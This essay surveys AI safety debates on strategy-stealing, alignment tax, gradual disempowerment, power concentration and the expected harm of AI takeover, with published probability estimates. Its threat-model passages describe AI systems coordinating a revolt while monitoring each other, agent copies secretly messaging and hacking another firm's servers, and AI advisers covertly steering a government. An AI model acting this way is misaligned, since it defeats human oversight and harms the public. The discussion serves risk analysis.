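The general form of this reply comes from Christiano (2019), *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He took the name from a game theory argument. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts a player. The second player therefore can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Christiano's assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with the same resources and an aligned AI can have it do the equivalent and gain about as much. If unaligned systems start with 1 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 1 per cent.

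The humans copy the rival's way of gaining influence but keep their own purposes. Suppose an unaligned system builds solar farms and reinvests all its profit in more of them. A human-owned fund can tell its AI to do the same for thirty years. The rival gets no advantage from its indifference to people during that time, because the fund isn't spending much on people either. The fund ends up with what Christiano calls "flexible influence", which its owners can then use for any purpose.

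Christiano did not expect the assumption to hold without exception. People care about many things besides the distant future, so an AI that cared about nothing else would have an advantage. In his example, the AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on future influence, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99 per cent. The AI then ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence. He regarded this as a one-time loss and thought the majority might win some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

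Wei Dai objected that if people would wish on reflection that they had cared more about the long term, even a single loss could waste much of the future's potential value. He also saw a conflict between an AI that defers to what its user wants now and one that competes well. A user may never adopt a complex strategy because she can't understand it, while an unaligned rival can use such a strategy without anyone understanding it. Christiano answered that he had broader wishes in mind than "start a car company". The owner asks the AI to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, and the AI works out how. She then doesn't need to understand the strategy, but she has to trust a system that she can't check. The assumption therefore requires alignment by Christiano's own demanding standard, under which a system does what its owner really wants even when nobody is looking.

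Humans gain nothing by copying some strategies. A rival that needs neither food nor air could release a deadly pathogen, but people who did the same would only harm themselves. Greenblatt relied on strategy-stealing only once people were physically protected against such weapons. He was optimistic that this protection would be in place within a year or two of AI becoming vastly superhuman, though he allowed that huge problems could arise before then. Once people were protected, he thought none of the objections he had heard described a threat to humanity's existence, provided everyone had a superintelligent and aligned representative.

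### What looking after people costs

In his 2021 exchange with Critch, Christiano estimated how much someone would lose by saving less than others. If others save 99 per cent of their income on average and you save 95 per cent, he wrote, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of it will have fallen by about half.

The simplest way to check this is to assume that wealth grows in proportion to its owner's savings rate. While everyone else's wealth grows 10,000-fold, yours grows by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, so your share changes by a factor of:

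10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

That is a loss of about 31 per cent. Christiano did not give his assumptions, but other assumptions bring the loss closer to half. If owners spend 46 per cent of the gross return on replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment, the gap of four points is larger relative to the remaining growth, and your share falls to 0.50 of its original size. If instead you spend 5 per cent of everything you own once per doubling of the economy, while others spend 1 per cent, growth of 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings and leaves you with 0.58 of your original share. The table gives the fraction of the original share that remains under each assumption, for savings rates of 95 and 80 per cent.

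| Your savings rate (others save 99%) | Wealth grows in proportion to savings | Replacement takes 46% of the gross return | Spending comes out of total wealth once per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Christiano's point holds at 95 per cent under all three assumptions, because losing half your share over so much growth is a slow decline. It looks weaker at 80 per cent. You would still be at least 370 times richer than when you started, but a group that once owned half the world would own a small minority of it. That matters wherever the richest bidder wins, as in a contest for land or political influence.

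The calculation also assumes that people spend a constant fraction of a growing income, although the cost of a comfortable life need not grow at all. Suppose a family's capital earns 100 a year, its living costs stay at 20, and the rate of return is constant. The family saves 80 per cent of its income at first, and 98 per cent once its income has grown tenfold. In the long run its wealth settles at 80 per cent of what it would have been with no spending. A family whose capital earns 100 but whose living costs are 120 runs down its capital until nothing is left. The defenders' argument is therefore strong for humanity as a whole and for people with substantial capital, but it doesn't hold for anyone whose capital can't support them.

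Much depends on whether living costs would stay fixed. Greenblatt wrote that feeding everyone takes about 1 per cent of world output today, and that this share would fall as AI made output grow. One reader objected that the land and energy that sustain a person could be far more valuable if used to run AI. He added that feeding people was a low bar, and that letting them live as comfortably as they do now would take roughly all of today's output, though output would be growing. If output grew 10,000-fold, all of today's output would be 0.01 per cent of the new total, so the objection applies mainly to the transition, when the economy is perhaps twice its present size. It would apply for longer if the price of land and energy kept pace with growth.

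The reader also compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. One spends half on a human and half on five AIs, and the other spends it all on ten AIs. Investors will choose the company without the human. That is a good reason to expect people to lose their jobs, but the investors can still be human. Greenblatt didn't dispute the job losses. He expected that some people would stay in control and could cheaply support everyone else, but he didn't think the typical person should find this reassuring.

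The reader applied the same reasoning to countries. A country that pays its citizens an income might fall behind one that spends everything on power. Christiano's figures suggest that this would happen slowly, and he said taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than in his example. Low-tax countries might gain ground on the rest, but he thought this would be slower still, and tiny compared with what people usually lose in wars. He cited Shulman for the claim that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. Christiano saw more obvious dangers in a war between blocs with high and low savings rates, or a race into space with insecure property rights. He wanted people who worry about competition to think about treaties that would prevent those wars.

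### Whether the alignment tax is paid once or repeatedly

These figures cover only the cost of looking after people. Humans also have to keep their AI systems aligned, and the *alignment tax* is the speed, money or capability they give up by doing so instead of using unaligned systems. To show how the tax could matter, a critic of Greenblatt described a contest between two groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same order but adds that its humans must stay in charge. Whichever group has more power at the end of the week survives. The critic predicted that group A would survive, with its humans no longer in power.

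Greenblatt asked why both groups couldn't survive, and proposed a different version in which company A wants power for the AI systems that descend from its own, company B wants as many resources as possible to stay under its humans' control, and nobody else intervenes. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, B wins almost half the time, because its AI can seek power in the same way as A's while setting aside a tiny fraction of its resources to keep people alive.

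If alignment isn't solved, B stops for a month to work on it. It now wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two months of the six-month range. Greenblatt supposed that the month of work might have a 50 per cent chance of success, so B's chance of winning with aligned systems is:

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of what it was. In another sixth of cases B wins the race but its systems are not aligned, and in the remaining two-thirds A wins. Greenblatt accepted that the delay was a serious disadvantage. But he described the cause as a failure to align AI in time and a company that doesn't care whether humans keep control, which he considered a different problem from gradual disempowerment.

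He also thought that B would be delayed only once, and that his critic expected repeated delays. Suppose each new generation of AI needs another month of alignment work. Even if the work always succeeds, B's chance of staying ahead falls from one in two to one in three after the first delay and one in six after the second. After the third, B has no chance, because its lead was never more than three months.

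Greenblatt's critic gave two reasons why the tax might keep coming back. Even a perfectly aligned system is dangerous to trust until somebody has good evidence that it is aligned. Gathering that evidence takes resources, so developers who release a system because it "seems aligned" will move faster. An aligned system might also tell its owner that it can build a successor that would beat the competition and has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. An owner who accepts seven such offers in a row has less than an even chance of still having an aligned system (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Davidson, making the best case he could for the view he opposes, suggested a third reason, that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and does more complex things, so each generation would have to solve a harder problem than the one before.

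Greenblatt answers that reasonably aligned systems would align their successors, and might get better at it. Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment research give this some support, but the training also made models worse at following instructions. If nobody improved the methods, each new model would lose some ability again.

Human control could survive even a permanent competitive disadvantage. If human-controlled systems grow 5 per cent more slowly than their rivals, then once the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, humans have 63 per cent of what they would otherwise have had. The rivals would have to grow by a factor of 10^20 before that figure fell to 10 per cent. If human-controlled systems grow 20 per cent more slowly, the figure is 16 per cent after 10,000-fold growth. But in a race that one company wins outright, a few weeks' delay can decide the outcome. The critic's case is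 therefore strongest where a small lead lets one side take the rest, which is also where an AI takeover would be easiest.

### A subculture that spreads because others copy it

Critch agreed with Christiano that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when organisations that want nothing except more power might quickly outcompete everyone else. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A subculture forms inside A that values efficient business above all else. The change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B never meet to stop it. The subculture makes A more productive, for example by developing fully automated companies, and eventually A threatens B. By then A's leaders can do little about the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up. Power gradually passes to people who don't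 care whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control too, even though their technology is aligned with them the whole time.

Christiano asked why the subculture, which wants power for its own sake, would win when people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to gain influence. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to gain influence will often be to copy the subculture or invest in it, which makes such organisations more common. He thought they would cooperate easily because they all want the same thing, and that they would have a reason to deceive the rest of B about where this was heading.

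Critch supported this with Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate better. Christiano doubted that it applied, and asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China both have widget industries. For shared values to give the widget makers an advantage, American firms would have to give their know-how to Chinese firms. But an American firm that did this would do worse than one that sold its know-how for as much as it could get, and selling it would also benefit the United States. Critch answered that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both gained from it. He thought the parts of each company that became good at such deals would be those that competition had selected for speed and simplicity. Those parts would be less aligned with human survival than the company they came from, even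 though each deal, taken on its own, would look good for that company.

Christiano accepted that the subculture would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but he did not think Critch had explained how it reached that point. Slightly faster growth can't explain it, because the savings calculation shows that a small difference has little effect even over enormous growth. Copying can spread a way of working much faster, but it harms B only if B takes on the subculture's values along with its methods. If B's pension fund buys shares in the subculture's companies, B's pensioners receive the profits and can spend them as they like. This is how Christiano expects strategy-stealing to work. The danger is greater if B hires the subculture's managers to run its own ministries and they bring their belief that human welfare is a cost to be cut.

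In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson offered a possible answer to Christiano's question. People who see the danger may be reluctant to start AI companies or use AI heavily, because they disapprove of where AI is going. Those who do get involved change their beliefs so they can feel they are acting sensibly. The subculture would then win because its opponents had either stayed out of the contest or joined the subculture. Davidson presented this as the best argument for a position he mostly rejects. An aligned AI could run companies on behalf of cautious owners, but only if they were willing to let it.

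### Capital without wages

Davidson thinks people would keep control through what they own, what they buy and the offices they hold. When AI does all the work, people no longer earn wages, but some still own land, companies and computers. If AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Davidson did not see why competition would push people to let AI systems own capital, since an owner can stay competitive by telling an AI to make her as much money as possible and leaving it unsupervised.

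Davidson thought people would probably keep most of the wealth even if AI systems earned wages. If an AI does work worth $10,000 a month and needs $1,000 of computing, developers will run more copies until competition drives the wage down to about $1,000, which leaves the AI with nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI incomes at more than 50 per cent. A critic replied that the same reasoning would show that corporations can never grow, because competition should make their expenses equal to their revenue. In practice, some corporations earn more than they spend and use the surplus to build lasting advantages. Davidson accepted that wages wouldn't fall to subsistence but thought they might come close. He was more interested in the critic's idea that AI systems could blur the line between spending on themselves and spending on the business. An AI that manages a data centre could buy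 more chips to run itself on and record them as an investment, and neither a wage limit nor an income tax would stop it.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that some rich people have always kept control of a great deal while contributing neither labour nor thought. Kulveit's reply to Davidson suggests why this may be weak evidence. Property rights, which people in Britain or the United States think of as very stable, exist because a state enforces them. Rich people in the past lived in states that also needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and nobody knows how well a state without those needs would protect property. Kulveit added that it is hard to own a representative share of a radically changing economy, because the most valuable companies of the next decade may not exist yet.

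Davidson asked why the state would matter more in such a world, since property already depends on it completely. A commenter answering for Kulveit said that wages limit the harm from losing property. Someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, but a pensioner who loses her pension might. He also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another reader objected that such investment restrictions would limit AI systems at least as much as people. The commenter replied that AI systems owned by a successful company would already have inside access and could multiply quickly. The reader still didn't see why they would gain influence faster than people with the same access and their own AI help. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would favour humans who can invest early, at the expense of both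 AI systems and other humans.

Davidson suggested that governments could tax AI and give everyone a sum of money, to make ordinary people less dependent on the state. The law would require people to invest the money and let them spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income that did not depend on yearly decisions about redistribution. This would work if the returns covered living costs. Kulveit's objection would still apply, since a later government could repeal the law, and citizens whose labour nobody needed could not strike in protest.

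### Who decides what people want

Davidson accepted that AI would produce most of the culture that people consume, but he argued that people with money would still decide what sells. He also expected imitation to offer some protection. People whom AI exploits with addictive content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who chose better and did well.

Kulveit thought this treated culture too much like a market. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but those preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of it can shape demand. He pointed to anonymous accounts in right-wing American discussions on Twitter, some of them run by people in India and Pakistan to earn small payments. In his view, these accounts influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than their owners. Davidson replied that Musk remains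 exceptionally productive, and that an idea that left him unable to stop looking at his phone would not spread for long. He added that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. The commenter speaking for Kulveit asked why humans then already produce so much clickbait. Many owners would tell their AI to make money however it could, and companies would compete to produce the content that worked best.

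Imitation would probably protect people from addiction, since anyone can see its effects and the addict bears most of them. It seems to protect them much less from the belief that handing power to AI is good. In Davidson's strongest case for gradual disempowerment, believers gain wealth and status compared with their neighbours while humanity as a whole loses control, so imitation would spread the belief. Davidson considered a trade in which a group gains 5 per cent in relative status over twenty years and adds one percentage point to the later risk of human extinction. If every group made that trade, the gains in status would cancel out, leaving only the added risk. He doubted that many people would accept the trade, because people who expect very long and pleasant lives should become more careful.

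One commenter used the court of Louis XVI to explain why AI might not win such a contest of ideas. The court read Voltaire, who attacked its privileges, because none of the few writers who defended the aristocracy were as witty. The commenter argued that AI would make witty writing easy to produce, so even if groups on humanity's side paid for only 1 per cent of the content, it could be about as engaging as the rest, and people would choose whichever message they preferred. He also thought Voltaire had succeeded partly by being right, and hoped that AI systems in an open debate would persuade people to give up power only if that really was the better choice. His argument assumes that people would still prefer the message that favours humans, which Kulveit thinks an AI-made culture could change.

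### Formal office

Davidson's case is strongest for the people at the top. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. He questioned why these people would compete so hard that they all lost power, since truthful assistants could warn them and meeting repeatedly would make cooperation easier to sustain. He suggested that even in the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems fought over the economy, then take charge of whatever those systems had won.

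Kulveit doubted that formal power would continue to bring real power. He again cited the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes. The commenter who objected that kings lost their powers through violence or the threat of it also cited the American colonies, which broke away in a war, and Louis XVI, whose subjects executed him after he resisted his own assembly.

Another commenter described how rulers could lose power without being overthrown. Medieval kings had complete power in theory but depended on the lords, who accepted a king because his court could settle their disputes without much bloodshed. When kings later gained something like the absolute power they had always claimed, this justification disappeared. On this account, an office keeps its power as long as it does something useful for people who could otherwise resist it. A president whose AI systems run the whole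 state, and answer to the state, does nothing that anyone needs and could become a figurehead, but one whose machine soldiers answer to him personally needs nobody's consent. The history of kings therefore matters less here than whether government systems would be loyal to the institution or to the person in charge, a question raised earlier in the debate.

Defenders can use the violence in that history to argue that people who hold power fight to keep it. But *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that would give them no clear moment to resist. A later article, *human empowerment in an ai society*, treats this process as one of the central ways advanced AI could fail.

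Davidson tried to describe how leaders might see the danger and still fail to stop it. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of states and hundreds of influential executives and officials, many with ideologies that deny there is a problem. They don't expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to act. An agreement would also require each side to check the other's AI. The American system could verify the Chinese one only by inspecting all its code and training data, but China wouldn't allow this because the American system, itself unverified, might pass on China's secrets. Neither side could therefore let its system be inspected first. The two sides could avoid this problem by jointly training a system they both trust, but that would require the same openness from the start.

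Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. Still, he guessed that all humans losing power despite alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe. He gave no calculation for this. A critic objected that a danger doesn't have to be as likely as takeover to be worth considering, only likely enough, and Davidson agreed to qualify what he had written.

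## The argument that takeover accounts for most of the expected harm

Davidson's guess that humans would rarely lose all power once alignment was solved is part of a wider argument that safety researchers should concentrate on AI takeover because it accounts for most of the expected harm from AI. Its proponents argue that takeover is likely enough to worry about and would destroy nearly everything of value. Writers on both sides have published probabilities, but they usually use the same terms for different events, and few say how bad each event would be.

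### Probability times severity

The expected harm of a danger is its probability multiplied by its severity. Comparing dangers requires a common scale of severity, for example from 0, if the future keeps all its value, to 1, if it loses all of it. The total is the sum over the different dangers:

expected harm = (probability of A × severity of A) + (probability of B × severity of B) + …

The sum is correct only if no outcome appears in it twice.

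Christiano told Filan in 2021 that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. He expected a loss close to 100 per cent if people were certain to fail as badly as possible, so his estimate corresponds to a chance of total failure between one in ten and one in five. He counted this among the worst dangers, but thought it accounted for only a minority of the gap between what humanity could achieve and what it will achieve. Dangers unrelated to AI account for some of the rest.

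Where the next researcher should go depends on both the expected harm from each danger and how far a year's work would lower its probability. The following example uses invented numbers for a team that could spend a year on either of two dangers.

| | AI takeover | Rule by a few humans |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 10% |
| Severity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| How far the team lowers the probability | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
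| Harm averted | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Even if takeover accounts for 80 per cent of the expected harm, a team could do twice as much good by working to prevent rule by a few people. This could happen if many people already work on takeover and hardly anyone has tried the obvious measures against rule by a few. A defender therefore needs to show that takeover accounts for a large share of the harm and that more work would still noticeably reduce the risk of takeover.

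### The published estimates

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which he first circulated in 2021, estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by multiplying six conditional probabilities. He gave 65 per cent to the relevant kind of AI becoming possible and affordable by 2070, 80 per cent to people having strong incentives to build it, and 40 per cent to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. Given those three conditions, he gave 65 per cent to some systems seeking power in harmful ways, 40 per cent to this growing until humanity loses power for good, and 95 per cent to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

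Critch gave his 2021 estimates as bets he would make in an imaginary prediction market. He put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of takeover by a single power at 3 per cent or less. He said both estimates had fallen significantly in about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harmful outcomes and governments were pushing to regulate the industry.

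Christiano published a fuller set of guesses in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent, and split this into the three parts in the table below. He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* provides the most recent group estimate, based on 59 people who attended a summit on existential security in February 2026. Its organisers asked for one probability covering both extinction and permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show how the risk divides between takeover and other routes.

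| Who and when | The event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% |
| Critch, 2021 | A "race-to-the-bottom" this century in which rival cultures loosen their control of AI | At least 10% |
| Critch, 2021 | A unipolar "world takeover" event | At most about 3% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
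| Christiano, 2023 | Additional chance of extinction, without takeover | 9% |
| Christiano, 2023 | "messing it up in some other way", such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| A commenter on Christiano's guesses, 2023 | AI takeover, out of 31% for all bad outcomes | 24% |
| A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | "something in the ballpark of gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy" | About 40% |
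| The same commenter, 2025 | Scheming that leads to "direct takeover", after safety measures | About 10% |
| Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | All humans disempowered "despite technical alignment being solved" | "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe" |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | Median 25%, mean 34% |
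| A commenter on that survey, 2026 | AI takeover in the next ten years | About 35% |

These people disagree about whether takeover is the largest danger. Critch and the commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* think it is much smaller than the alternatives, while the person who answered Christiano attributes more than three-quarters of the bad outcomes to it. That person said the world seemed really robust, so that only active effort would derail it, but also assigned a third of the total probability to futures that fit none of the categories. Christiano replied that he thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures that nothing outside the system would correct.

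In Christiano's figures, takeover makes up 22 of the 46 points, or 48 per cent. But if the outcomes behind the other 24 points are on average less than about 0.92 times as bad as takeover, takeover accounts for more than half of the expected harm. With numbers this rough, the claim depends almost entirely on how bad the other outcomes would be.

A commenter on *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* thought the risk from power concentration was equal to or greater than the risk of AI takeover. The post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the probability of stable autocracy as the default result of current trends at more than 50 per cent, partly on the basis of a simulation. It deserves little weight, because it is by one forum writer who expected to be wrong in specific ways. The people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* still most often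 described takeover as the way AI might cause an existential disaster, although some emphasised instability, extreme inequality and the collapse of institutions.

### Categories that do not match

The table alone is not enough to rank the dangers. Critch's 3 per cent covers only a takeover that leaves one power in charge, while his 10 per cent covers races to the bottom that end in human extinction. Shulman asked whether the 10 per cent would include a robot rebellion by software from more than one company or country, which he considered a substantial possibility. If it does, part of what Critch counted as a race to the bottom is AI takeover by most defenders' definition, and would be a reason to work on alignment.

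The commenter's 40 per cent has a much lower threshold than Critch's 10 per cent because it includes the loss of democracy, which can happen while everyone stays alive and some humans hold enormous power. The estimates also have different time limits. Carlsmith's runs to 2070, Critch's to the end of the century, and Christiano's to ten years after powerful AI.

An older survey of leading AI safety and governance researchers, published in 2021, separated the routes. Assuming that AI causes an existential catastrophe, respondents gave on average 16 per cent to takeover by a single superintelligence, 16 per cent to takeover by many systems that seek influence, and 18 per cent to a slower loss of control as AI pursues goals that are easy to measure. War and misuse got 26 per cent and everything else 25 per cent (the total is 101 because of rounding). The researchers who compiled the results counted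 the first three routes as takeover, which gives it about half of the total. But Davidson likens the slower loss of control to the kind of gradual disempowerment he finds most distinctive, and excluding that route leaves takeover with 32 per cent.

The same problem affects power concentration, so the commenter's estimates can support opposite rankings. If Davidson is right that rule by a few is ten times as likely as all humans losing power, the commenter's 40 per cent divides into about 36 per cent for rule by a few and 4 per cent for all humans losing power.

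| Where rule by a few humans belongs | Takeover | Structural danger |
|---|---|---|
| With gradual disempowerment, as the commenter had it | 10% | 40% |
| In a category of its own, with 36% | 10% | 4% |
| With takeover, because somebody seizes control | 46% | 4% |

In the first row, structural danger is four times as likely as takeover. In the second, takeover is more than twice as likely as structural danger, though power concentration outweighs both. Both rows rest on the same beliefs about the world. The example combines two people's judgements, and Davidson might well reject the 36 per cent. The last row also supports the focus on alignment less than it seems to, since making an AI obey its owner does not stop an owner who wants to seize control.

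A single course of events can also fall into more than one category. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* notes that misaligned takeover and gradual disempowerment could both lead to power concentration, and instead distinguishes cases by whether someone seeks the power or it shifts without anyone intending it. In a slow slide from democracy to dictatorship, for instance, someone may deliberately pursue power for years. Competition could also disempower most people quite quickly if companies released AI so persuasive that it drove people slightly mad.

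Even "disempowerment" is ambiguous. Davidson thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over could be a grave mistake. Several respondents to the 2026 survey did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. Others presumably counted any future in which AI makes the decisions. Two respondents could therefore expect the same future and give very different probabilities of disempowerment.

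### Takeover by many systems

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described many AI systems misbehaving at once as the most likely route to catastrophe, although the phrase "single-system alignment" can suggest that defenders fear one rogue AI. In his scenario, AI already runs factories, data centres, investment firms and much of law enforcement, and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. One system that behaves badly is usually not a problem, because others would oppose it or alert humans. The danger is that all the most capable systems share the same flaw and act on it at the same time.

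Christiano compared this to a revolt. As long as each system expects the others to obey, it has no reason to rebel, since the others would crush it. If it expects the others to join in, it does better to rebel too. A war could move the systems from obedience to revolt by making it harder for humans to notice and correct problems, and so could a few early rebels whose success encourages the rest. He considered these outcomes plausible, at "tens of percent", but not very likely.

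On this account, war and competition make takeover more likely, so the structural dangers and takeover are partly the same risk. Aligning individual systems still matters a great deal, because aligned systems have no reason to join a takeover.

It can be hard to draw a line between one system and many. Suppose a developer tests the hacking ability of many copies of its AI agent, which are supposed to work separately. The copies find a way to exchange messages, and a large group of them breaks into another company's servers without being asked.

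In Critch and Krueger's scheme, this is a single/multi case, with one firm and many agents. It can be described as one organisation whose AI does something the organisation hasn't authorised, which is the problem single-system alignment is meant to solve, or as many systems acting together. Which description is more useful depends on whether the developer could have predicted the conduct by testing one agent at a time. If so, ordinary alignment work covers such cases. If the conduct arises only once the agents can exchange messages, researchers also have to study groups of agents, even where every agent serves the same firm.

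### Power concentration as a harm

In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours still ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem, but places rule by a small group among the world's most pressing problems. Power is already unequal. The three richest men are worth around $1 trillion, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. But no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

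Large projects have needed many willing people, which has limited what small groups can do. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A group with an AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone that its project was acceptable. 80,000 Hours describes three ways this could end in rule by a few, each of which makes the others easier. The group could seize control of a government, perhaps with military AI under its control, grow so rich that it can ignore governments, or damage other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

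The organisation illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. Apex is the first to automate AI research, and the United States government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council on which Apex has three of nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the country's AI computing, the council's economic models predict collapse, and he drops the idea. The models favour Apex, but too subtly for weaker systems to detect. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control outright, but they don't need to, because their systems already steer every major decision.

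Whether this is a failure of alignment depends on whose AI it is. Apex's systems do exactly what its executives want, but from the council's point of view they are misaligned, because they pretend to give honest advice while serving someone else. The president would see little difference between these advisers and a misaligned AI steering the country towards its own goals.

The harm could last a very long time because rulers would probably use their advantage in AI to protect their position. 80,000 Hours also considers the counterarguments that a world with fewer powerful actors might face less risk from some other AI dangers, and that the future might still turn out all right if a small group ruled.

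Some readers doubt that all concentrations of power are equally bad. In a discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader argued that an American lead in AI would make concentrated power less likely than a Chinese lead, since China is already a one-party state and the United States has a long tradition of individual rights. Another expected an overwhelming advantage to affect how a nation treats the rest of the world more than its identity or history would. Nobody in that exchange had evidence about how a democracy behaves when it no longer needs its citizens' work, and the case for American restraint rests on a period when the country still needed that work.

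### How bad each outcome would be

Greenblatt argued that takeover differs in kind from other dangers. He found several dangers at least somewhat plausible if people failed to cooperate: misaligned AI seeking power, humans seizing power, the spread of weapons such as engineered diseases, and industrial growth explosive enough to boil the oceans. He thought only misaligned power-seeking would very plausibly leave all humans without power. A disease would have to kill everyone to do so, which he doubted would happen without an accompanying AI takeover, and he expected governments to coordinate before industry boiled the oceans.

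Christiano found it pretty plausible that, even without misalignment, more than half of all people would die in conflicts during a very rapid period of AI progress. Takeover's share of the expected harm therefore depends on how harm is measured. It accounts for nearly all of the harm if that means the permanent loss of human control, but a smaller share if it means deaths. Christiano put an 11 per cent chance on most humans dying because of a takeover and 9 per cent on most dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, so takeover accounts for only 55 per cent of the risk of most humans dying.

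People also disagree about how deadly a takeover would be. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill half of the people alive in expectation and carry a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years. A commenter on the 2026 survey put the chance of takeover within ten years at 35 per cent. Together, these estimates imply about a 9 per cent chance of extinction from such a takeover. Another participant in these debates thinks the human species survives in most worlds where AI takes power. Supporting all of present civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so humans would survive if even a tiny fraction of AI systems cared slightly about keeping some of them around. One reader doubted this and thought extinction was the most likely result.

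If humanity usually survives an AI takeover, the takeover is bad mainly because something other than humanity decides the future. Rule by a few humans is bad for nearly the same reason. One of Greenblatt's critics made this point about a world in which alignment is solved but one to three people hold power. Those people might become immortal, grow steadily more corrupt and permanently lock in their own values. The great majority would have no more influence over this future than over one ruled by AI, though they might be better off materially.

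Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests that future AI systems will on average meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He argues that humans fall far short of their own standards and that current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest. He offered this as a rough research note, and he still considers AI takeover a serious risk. One commenter on the forum copy replied that people who had previously discussed the question mostly concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover, and noted that readers were treating "might be worse" as if it meant "will be worse in expectation".

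Comparing a randomly chosen person with a randomly chosen AI is misleading because, as a contributor to the same discussion pointed out, whoever takes over probably has much worse values than average. Researchers also know much less about what AI values will be than about human values, so the worst AI values could be much worse than the worst human ones. Suppose, for illustration, that people average 0 on some scale of moral quality, with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. A typical AI is then better than a typical person. But if both follow a bell curve, the worst 5 per cent of people average about −2.1 and the worst 5 per cent of AI systems about −5.2.

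The example assumes, doubtfully, that takeovers by humans and by AI come from equally extreme cases. A fairly ordinary politician might seize power out of fear of a rival, whereas an AI that takes over has by definition failed to do what people wanted. Allowing for this would lower the severity of human rule further. But if people can build AI that meets human moral standards better than people do, only a very unusual AI would take over, and the danger would come from how unusual it was. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The evidence therefore supports treating AI takeover as somewhat worse on average than rule by a few, but not so much worse that a defender can ignore power concentration. At a severity of 0.7, for example, a 15 per cent chance of rule by a few carries as much expected harm as a 10.5 per cent chance of complete loss.

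### How much effort changes the probabilities

Christiano once guessed that the chance of takeover by the AI systems that humans build would be around 50 per cent if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with his actual estimate of 15 per cent. On these figures, effort of all kinds removes about 35 percentage points of risk. We can infer little from this about how much one more researcher would reduce the risk, because most of the gain may come from simple precautions that companies would take anyway to make a good product. He also warned that "no effort" is hard to imagine coherently.

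Someone asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit the field. Without giving a number, he answered that his predictions were not very related to any alignment research currently under way, because it was so unclear how hard the problem is. If it is easy, companies will probably solve it without help, and if it is extremely hard, a few more researchers won't make much difference. An additional researcher matters most if the difficulty is somewhere in between, and Christiano is uncertain enough that this is quite possible.

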